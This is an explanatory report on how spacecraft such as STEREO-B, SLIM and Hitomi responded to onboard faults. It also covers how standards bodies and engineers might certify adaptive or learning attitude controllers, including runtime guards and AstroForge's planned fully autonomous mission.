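STEREO-B was one of two NASA spacecraft that observed the Sun from different directions. By 2014 it had outlived its five-year goal and had one worn gyroscope unit left, which operators kept switched off to save it. The spacecraft would soon pass behind the Sun and be out of contact for weeks. If no command arrived for about three days, a timer that operators could not disable would restart the spacecraft.

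NASA rehearsed the procedure on both STEREO spacecraft. STEREO-A passed its test in July 2014. STEREO-B restarted as planned at the end of its test on 1 October, but NASA then lost contact with it. Although the two spacecraft were nearly identical, STEREO-A's success was weak evidence of how STEREO-B would behave with its own ageing parts.

NASA (2015) reconstructs what probably happened. The restart switched the star tracker off and on, and the tracker then failed to find an attitude. Fault protection turned on the gyroscopes as a substitute, but one failed within seconds and reported a false rotation. The only other working sensors were coarse Sun sensors, which do not measure rotation rate. The controller sped up the wheels to stop the rotation, but the reading persisted, and eventually at least one wheel reached its limit. The thrusters then fired to remove momentum, but because they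 relied on the same gyroscope, they added momentum until a time limit stopped them after seven minutes.

The spacecraft was left spinning fast. It settled into a rotation that kept its panels edge-on to the Sun, and the battery ran down within hours.

A short equation shows why this false reading did more immediate damage than Hitomi's. Suppose the controller applies a torque of −c times the measured rate. If the sensor adds a constant error β to the true rate ω, then

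Jω′ = −c(ω + β),

and the true rate settles at −β. Hitomi therefore turned slowly and steadily. If the reading is stuck at β whatever the spacecraft does, then

Jω′ = −cβ,

and the rotation grows until the actuators reach their limits. This fits NASA's account of STEREO-B, although the real signal was also noisy.

Adaptation could have made the stuck reading more dangerous. The simple adaptive law introduced at the start compares measured acceleration with predicted acceleration. A stuck rate reading shows no acceleration, so the law would lower its estimate of the wheels' effectiveness and command more torque. The spacecraft would spin up faster because the software had attributed a sensor fault to the wheels.

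The evidence for this sequence is limited. Engineers recovered only three packets of telemetry from after the restart, and none gave a general report on the spacecraft's condition. NASA's *STEREO MOC Status Report* (2014) called the explanation highly suspected but unconfirmed. When NASA briefly regained contact in August 2016, the spacecraft was rotating about the axis that the explanation predicts. This supports the explanation but doesn't confirm every step.

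Two comparisons suggest that neither fault alone would have caused the loss. In an earlier gyroscope failure, when the star tracker was working, false data pulled the spacecraft several degrees off target, but fault protection took the gyroscopes out of use within about a minute and the spacecraft recovered. STEREO-A later restarted 35 times behind the Sun. At least once its tracker was slow to recover, but its gyroscopes worked for the two hours it needed them. According to the status report, STEREO's fault protection was not designed for simultaneous failures.

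NASA concluded that software should ignore a gyroscope as soon as its built-in test reports a problem, and that calculating rotation from all available sensors helps. *Saving NASA's STEREO-B* (2015) says the team could have fixed this kind of problem if the spacecraft had stayed in contact.

### SLIM's last 34 seconds

SLIM, a small Japanese lander, was hovering about 50 metres above the Moon on 20 January 2024 when the nozzle of one of its two main engines broke off. Total thrust fell to about 55% at 00:19:18 Japanese time, and the lander touched down at about 00:19:52 (Sakai, 2024, *Smart Lander for Investigating Moon (SLIM) Results from the Moon Landing*).

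Although a radio signal takes only about 2.6 seconds to travel to the Moon and back, the need to diagnose the problem first ruled out help from the ground. Tasker's *Landing on the Moon* describes staff who used a four-key keyboard to compare pictures as fast as they could earlier in the descent. Even they could not have stopped a wrong correction that had already begun. JST, Japan's science and technology agency, reported that Sakai, the project manager, later described the team as "completely helpless" during the landing.

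The lander survived largely because of its hardware. One engine at full power could just support SLIM's weight on the Moon, but could not also slow its descent. The controller must also have increased the remaining engine's thrust. If the thrust had stayed at 55% of the weight, a lander starting from a hover would have hit the ground at 8.5 m/s after about 12 seconds. SLIM took 34 seconds and landed at about 1.4 m/s, below its planned range of 1.8 to 2.8 m/s.

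The two engines normally cancelled each other's sideways push, so losing one made SLIM drift east. At the end of the hover, the software detected an abnormality and changed mode. It tilted the lander to reduce the drift, went on to the landing sequence, and released two small rovers at a height of about 5 metres.

This response was largely programmed in advance. Sakai, Sawai and colleagues (2024) write in *Smart Lander for Investigating Moon (SLIM)* that the software "shifted into emergency mode" and released the rovers according to a sequence for abnormal situations. JAXA (2024) says the software identified the anomaly autonomously, which means only that no person told it to respond. None of these accounts describes the software learning a new model or changing its control law. They also omit what triggered the emergency mode and how engineers had tested it, so it is unclear how close this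 fault came to the mode's limits.

The cause was much less expected than the effect. *Smart Lander for Investigating Moon (SLIM) Project review press briefing* (Sakai, 2024) gives the most likely explanation. SLIM saved weight by letting its propellant pressure fall as the tanks emptied. Near the end of the descent, the small thrusters started firing at the same moment as the main engines, and the pressure dropped further. One main engine failed to light, and unburned propellant collected in it for about a second. When the small thrusters stopped, the propellant ignited with a shock that broke the nozzle. Engineers tested this explanation with a numerical model of the propulsion system, and it matched the flight data.

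SLIM's emergency mode, like Parker Solar Probe's safe modes, responded to a symptom, so it did not require a diagnosis of the cause of the failure. However, it could not handle all the consequences. SLIM touched down with a sideways speed and attitude outside the design limits and came to rest nose down, with its solar panels facing away from the Sun.

After SLIM landed, the team could intervene again. It had prepared a procedure for a landing without solar power, which it followed to download the landing data, take pictures, and disconnect the battery with 12% of its charge left. Sunlight reached the panels later in the lunar day, and the team regained contact with SLIM on 28 January.

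### What adaptation would have had to find

These missions differ most in how long people had to respond and in what the right response required.

| Mission | Time before serious harm | What onboard software would have had to find |
|---|---|---|
| Kepler | Months or longer | A new pointing direction in which sunlight balanced |
| Dawn in 2017 | No immediate danger | Which tested control method to select |
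| Hayabusa | Days | A new use for the ion engines' gas |
| Hitomi | About six and a half hours | That the rejected star tracker was right |
| STEREO-B | Probably minutes before the spin, then hours of power | That the gyroscope was wrong |
| SLIM | Seconds | How to land on one engine |

Only SLIM needed an immediate change in how it used its actuators, which is what adaptive control laws are for. A preprogrammed mode was enough to bring it to the surface. A controller that had learned to fly on one engine might have reduced the sideways speed and kept the lander upright, but nobody has published a simulation comparing such a controller with the preprogrammed mode.

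Kepler and Hayabusa each needed someone to find a new use for an existing force or part. An adaptive law that adjusts thruster gains cannot use xenon jets if its equations do not include them. Engineers could add such options before launch, much as Dawn's team added its hybrid mode before the spacecraft reached Ceres. The software would then only have to choose among methods people had already tested.

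Hitomi and STEREO-B most urgently needed to reject a false measurement. Both spacecraft carried, or had recently relied on, a sensor that could have exposed it. A more capable controller would not have helped while it acted on a wrong estimate of the rotation. A safety filter that takes its state from a broken gyroscope has the same problem. Independent sensors are therefore at least as important to safe adaptation as the adaptation method.

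Hitomi also shows how hard it would be to apply ordinary update checks to online learning. After losing the spacecraft, JAXA ruled that operators should normally use only control parameters verified before launch, and should test any others on a simulator or something comparable before sending them. Kepler's new controller went through two independent analyses. A network that changes its weights every few seconds produces new parameters far faster than people can test them, so the checks would have to run on board, using a model that the fault might already have made inaccurate.

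### Faults that leave little record

Six missions are too few to estimate how often any kind of response works, and they are not a random sample. Mission histories probably make automatic responses look more dangerous than they are, because agencies investigate a lost spacecraft in detail, while a fault that software handles correctly may get only a line in a weekly report. NASA convened a review board for the loss of STEREO-B, for example. The earlier gyroscope failure, which fault protection stopped in about a minute, appears in the 2015 presentation mainly as a graph that helps explain the loss.

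Famous rescues bias the record toward successes. People tell Kepler's story because the new controller worked, and the ideas the engineers rejected get much less attention.

None of the six spacecraft carried a controller that learned in flight, but the Hitomi and STEREO-B failures are documented in enough detail to recreate in a simulator, with a learning controller in place of the original. That would be a demanding test of how the controller handles false sensor data and wrong thruster settings, though both faults would now be anticipated.

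## What standards and engineers accept before flight

The agency or company that owns a robotic spacecraft largely decides how much evidence is enough to approve its controller. No regulator certifies the controller the way aviation authorities certify an airliner's. Owners usually follow standards written for conventional software, which make little provision for a controller that changes after approval. Newer guidance on machine learning deals mostly with networks that engineers freeze before flight.

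### The European space handbook

The European Cooperation for Space Standardization (ECSS), a joint effort of ESA, national agencies and industry, writes common standards for European space projects. Its *Machine learning handbook* (2024), which recommends the design behind InnoCube's Safety Cage, offers guidelines rather than requirements. The handbook's working group concluded that engineers cannot use the existing software requirements to verify machine learning for critical applications, because those requirements were written for deterministic control algorithms. ESA and other agencies had no finished standard for qualifying AI, so each project had to set its own.

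ECSS defines online learning as learning "where the ML model parameters can be updated based on data acquired during operation". In offline learning, "the ML model is frozen at the end of the development phase". ECSS expects six factors to affect verification, including whether learning is online or offline, safety criticality, and whether the software runs on board.

The handbook's scope statement excludes category A software, whose failure could kill people, but not online learning. A science satellite's attitude controller would normally fall into category B, where a failure can end the mission, so it is covered. However, the handbook's guidelines focus on supervised and unsupervised learning, while the three teams that flew neural network controllers in orbit used reinforcement learning.

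Many of the guidelines also assume that learning stops at some point. Engineers divide their data into a training set, a validation set for choosing settings, and a test set that they use only once, on the finished model. ECSS advises them to repeat the quality checks whenever the data change, and to store every division of the data so that they can reproduce the process. A controller that learns in orbit, however, gets new data with every measurement.

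It could still set some measurements aside for testing. If it took one a second for ten minutes and reserved a tenth, it would have 60. Even if these were independent and the updated model predicted all of them correctly, its true error rate could be as high as 4.9% at 95% confidence. Measurements taken seconds apart during one turn are far from independent, so the evidence would be weaker.

ECSS also asks engineers to define an operational design domain, the range of conditions in which the system is meant to work, and to check that their data cover it. ECSS expects a learned model to respond well to new situations only within its training domain. Engineers could therefore follow every guideline and still have no reason to trust a network after an unanticipated fault.

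### Aviation guidance and the unfinished joint standard

Aviation authorities use the term learning assurance for evidence about how engineers built a learned component. Engineers must show that the data represent real operating conditions, that they controlled the training process, and that the model works on data it has not seen. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's 2024 concept paper applies this approach to models frozen at approval and excludes online learning. In its 2024 roadmap, the US Federal Aviation Administration separates "learned" AI, which stays fixed in operation, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing, because the two need different kinds of assurance.

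SAE International and EUROCAE, which write technical standards for aviation, set up a joint working group on AI in 2019. ECSS reports that the group had more than 500 members and planned to publish a process standard in 2023. Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues, writing in *GURU* in November 2026, still described the standard as in development. Its planned first issue covers models trained offline, so it will not give engineers a way to approve a controller that learns in flight.

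ASTM International, another standards organisation, instead applies the Simplex design in its practice F3269, published in 2017 and revised in 2021. The practice covers aircraft with a "complex function" that engineers cannot fully assure by conventional means. Only the monitor, the switch and the backup (called a recovery function) need conventional assurance, so in principle the complex function could be a network that keeps learning.

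The practice was written for aircraft, which have recovery options that spacecraft lack. A small drone can end an emergency by landing or opening a parachute, but a spacecraft's recovery function may have to keep it pointed at the Sun for days, using the same wheels and sensors that caused the problem.

### What the certification studies found

Certification of civil flight software relies on requirements-based testing. Engineers write down what the software must do, trace each requirement to the code, and test whether the code meets it. For the most critical software, they must also show that the tests thoroughly exercise every decision in the code.

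Wilkinson, Lynch and Bharadwaj (2013) examined these rules for NASA in *Regulatory Considerations for Adaptive Systems* and found that requirements-based testing assumes that the software does not adapt. Bhattacharyya, Cofer and colleagues (2015) similarly concluded in *Certification Considerations for Adaptive Systems*, also for NASA, that certification depends on completely specifying and verifying the correct behaviour before operation.

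The simple adaptive law â′ = γx² shows why ordinary test coverage is not enough. One line of code updates the estimate, and any test that runs that line covers it. The code stays fixed, but the controller's gain depends on γ and on the values x has taken since the controller was switched on.

In 2008, NASA engineer Stephen Jacklin listed missing evidence that included better simulation, ways to determine whether and how fast an algorithm converges, measures of performance outside normal conditions, and in-flight monitors. Wilkinson and colleagues placed more weight on requirements for the whole system. They argued that engineers should first state what adaptation must achieve and which limits it must never break, then support those statements with mathematical models and formal proofs as well as tests. The FAA published a follow-up study in 2016.

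The table sets these proposals beside the assumptions they address.

| Usual assumption | Problem with an adaptive controller | Evidence proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements describe the correct behaviour | The correct command depends on the fault | Limits that hold whatever the controller learns |
| Tests exercise the code | The same code acts differently as its gains change | Simulation with proofs of stability and convergence |
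| The tested settings are the ones that fly | The settings change in flight | Bounds on the settings, and onboard monitors |
| Engineers agree on how to measure safety margins | The usual margins apply to fixed, linear loops | New measures for adaptive controllers |

A requirement on the whole system can be useful even when nobody knows which fault will occur. For example, a rule that the spacecraft must never rotate faster than 10 degrees per second makes sense whether or not the vehicle is damaged. But proving that the controller meets the requirement still takes assumptions about the damage, and Rushby considers such assumptions almost impossible to state usefully for aircraft. Rushby also proposed runtime certification, in which monitors check the assumptions of the safety argument during flight. The monitors would detect a failed assumption, but the vehicle would then need another way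 to stay safe.

### Three phases of training

Hobbs and colleagues expect learned spacecraft controllers to develop in at least three phases.

In the first phase, engineers train a network on the ground and freeze it, so they have ample time to test it before it flies. All the networks that have steered vehicles in orbit worked this way, including the Air Force Research Laboratory's. In the second phase, training continues on the ground with new flight data, and engineers send up a new version from time to time. InnoCube's team did something similar when it retrained its network between tests.

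In the third phase, training moves on board if algorithms become efficient enough or space computers fast enough. Hobbs and colleagues say that nobody has established concrete verification steps for any phase. They propose their framework as a likely path for the first two, and write that "verification of continuous learning on orbit is beyond the scope of this work".

The main difference between the last two phases is the time available for testing. Suppose engineers want 299 successful hardware tests of each new version, the number needed to support a failure rate below 1%. If each test takes six minutes, the series takes about 30 hours. A team that uploads a new network every week would have time to run these tests, but a network that updates its weights every second would change about 108,000 times before they finished.

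Software could instead train a copy of the network while the approved version keeps flying the spacecraft. The copy would take control only after passing checks, and its weights would stay fixed until the next approved change. This would again provide a fixed version to test, but the spacecraft would have to survive on the old controller until the new one was ready. The checks would also need a simulator that models the fault, unless the software tested the copy on the damaged spacecraft.

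### The trust gap

Formal proofs can only partly solve the trust gap, in which autonomous systems need more testing to be trusted but can't get that testing until they are trusted more. Hobbs and colleagues note that existing proof methods for neural networks work only for small sets of possible states and short periods, so they can't be used for complex spacecraft control.

Flight tests are also hard to replace. Sun Hur-Diaz leads work on autoNGC, navigation and control software that NASA tested near the Moon on its CAPSTONE spacecraft. "To really demonstrate that something works, you have to fly it," Hur-Diaz told NASA. Parts of autoNGC had already flown in Earth orbit, so the team did not have to trust all of it at once.

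Hobbs and colleagues see runtime assurance as a way to make flight tests less dangerous. A guard can correct an unsafe command and let the test continue, whereas a conventional safe mode would end it. Engineers can then collect data near the controller's limits, where data are most valuable and riskiest to obtain.

A rough calculation shows how much a guard could help. Suppose that a controller fails in 1% of trials and that every failure would destroy a spacecraft without a guard. An unguarded spacecraft would have a 5% chance of surviving 299 trials. If a guard stopped 98% of failures before they did damage, that chance would rise to 94%.

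But engineers would also need evidence that the guard is that reliable. To show with 95% confidence that it stops at least 98% of failures, they would need to see it stop 149 failures in a row. The 299 flights would produce only about three, so engineers would have to provoke almost all the failures on the ground. The guard narrows the trust gap because engineers can test a simple guard more thoroughly than a complex controller, but only for failures they know how to provoke.

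Operators can also trust a controller too much. Hobbs and colleagues want operators' trust to match how well a system performs in the situation where they use it. If a controller has made a hundred good turns on a healthy satellite, operators have good reason to trust it with the next similar turn, but much less reason after a reaction wheel seizes.

### The case for freezing or bounding the controller

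Engineers who train a controller only on the ground know exactly which version is flying. If it issues a bad command, they can replay the measurements that led to it, reproduce the mistake and correct it without putting the spacecraft at further risk. They can also retrain the controller after a fault, and a network whose weights are fixed in flight can still adjust if its inputs include recent motion. Training only on the ground seems the best choice for a spacecraft that can stay safe for weeks, because there is time to retrain the controller there.

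The argument is weaker when the spacecraft has only hours, as Hitomi and MAVEN did. A ground team might not have time to diagnose the fault, then train and test a network. Ground updates can also be dangerous, as Hitomi's untested thruster settings were.

A bounded adaptive law can react within seconds, and engineers still know what it is allowed to change. Testing five values of each of the Space Launch System's three adaptive gains, for example, would involve 125 combinations. A neural network with 2,000 weights has about 10⁶⁰² combinations even if each weight can take only two values. Engineers can also prove some properties of an adaptive law and reset its gains to their normal values if adaptation goes wrong.

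The fixed range is also the law's main weakness. To correct a reversed actuator, the range would have to include negative gains, but a negative gain would turn a healthy actuator the wrong way if the software misdiagnosed it as reversed.

### The case for any learner behind a guard

If the safety case rests on a verified guard, engineers can let a learner retrain itself without having to prove each new version safe.

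In their paper on GURU, a system of AI agents for engineering and operations, Grosvenor and colleagues at the company MSBAI argue for keeping learned models separate from the safety checks on them. The learned models propose actions, a separate set of rules checks those actions against hard limits, and a validated physical model or algorithm makes the final decision. They write that an AI "must never decide what counts as safe". They find a similar pattern in guidance for aviation, nuclear power and space, but acknowledge that these documents range from research papers to a proposed rule and do not form one certification system.

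They also insist that the check be independent of the learner. A network can produce wrong outputs with high confidence in conditions it was not trained on, so its confidence is useful evidence but cannot replace an outside check. Because a watchdog such as BetterNet relies on the network's own activations, a separate guard should still check the spacecraft's motion.

In GURU's tests on predicting collision risk in orbit, a learned model combined with validated orbital calculations scored highest of five methods. This supports combining learned and physical models, but it offers little evidence about learning in flight, because the network did not change during use and predicting another object's path is different from controlling a damaged spacecraft.

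The validated model that the final decision depends on is the harder problem, because its independence from the learner does not help if it still describes the undamaged vehicle, as in the braking example. This position is therefore strongest when the guard has a wide margin or enforces a limit that the spacecraft can satisfy without thrust.

### AstroForge's case for full authority

Autonomy-1, a spacecraft built by AstroForge, a US company that wants to mine asteroids, is due to launch in 2027 on the first flight of Stoke Space's Nova rocket. The company plans to complete the whole mission after separation "without a single command from the ground" (Wall, 2026, *Asteroid-mining company AstroForge to launch world's 1st autonomous space mission in 2027*). The spacecraft will still send data to Earth. Engineers will be able to follow the decisions of Solo, the company's AI system, but will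 not intervene (Speroni, 2026, *AstroForge presenta Autonomy-1*).

The company, quoted in Clubic's *Un vaisseau spatial piloté par une IA*, argues that deep-space missions have limited communications and depend on expensive ground stations and specialist teams. That dependence becomes harder to sustain as the number of spacecraft grows. Clubic's example is OSIRIS-REx, NASA's mission to the asteroid Bennu, which had about a hundred operators working in eight-hour shifts. AstroForge itself lost contact with its Odin spacecraft, which Speroni notes had communication and solar panel problems in 2025.

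The ban on commands also makes Autonomy-1 a clearer test. If operators could step in, nobody would know how many mistakes they had prevented. Somebody has to take this kind of risk to close the trust gap, and the risk is easier to justify on an uncrewed commercial spacecraft than on a flagship telescope. But Autonomy-1 also carries another organisation's instrument, COMPASS, which NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center developed to study the Sun.

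Ishaan Patel of In Orbit Aerospace similarly argues that satellites will become too numerous for people to monitor, according to The Vanguard USA's *In Orbit Aerospace pivots to onboard spacecraft autonomy*. The company first developed its software for vehicles re-entering the atmosphere, where hot plasma can block radio contact just as a fault becomes urgent. It plans a first flight in shadow mode in early 2027.

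The scarcity of ground help is a good reason to let software act when nobody on Earth can respond in time, but a much weaker reason to refuse available help, such as the help that saved MAVEN in 2022. Boeing (2026) has prototyped a more limited system that detects unusual behaviour, runs quick checks and takes preset safe steps when it cannot reach the ground. It can act during communication gaps while still allowing a rescue from the ground, although preset steps may not suit an unanticipated fault.

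AstroForge plans to test Solo in shadow mode on DeepSpace-2, the software's first flight, before using it on Autonomy-1. Solo will analyse live data and propose decisions while engineers stay in control. DeepSpace-2 is a 200 kg asteroid probe that will travel with Intuitive Machines' IM-3 lunar mission. AstroForge's mission page, *DeepSpace-2*, lists the launch for the fourth quarter of 2026.

This is a sensible first step, but one mission may include few serious faults. If Solo gave the right advice in all 20 of 20 independent cases, its error rate could still be as high as 14%. At that rate, it would have a 78% chance of getting at least one of the next ten decisions wrong.

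AstroForge has not said whether Solo learns during flight, and it may not. Solo runs on top of deterministic, physics-based flight software, monitors about 2,500 sensors for anomalies and decides what the spacecraft should do next. A system that does not learn in flight could do all of this by choosing among functions that engineers have already written, much as Dawn's team chose between tested ways to control the spacecraft. If a fault required a different way to control the wheels, Solo could help only if it could change the flight software's control laws or switch to an existing one that worked.

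A spacecraft that operates independently of the ground can also have limits on its onboard controller's authority. AstroForge says DeepSpace-2 uses separate microcontrollers for power, radios, temperature control and emergency shutdown of the propulsion system. The company designed the electronics so that the spacecraft can lose any single unit, including a reaction wheel, and still complete its mission. Autonomy-1 could keep the same separation, so that Solo ran the mission without commands from Earth but simpler software could overrule it.
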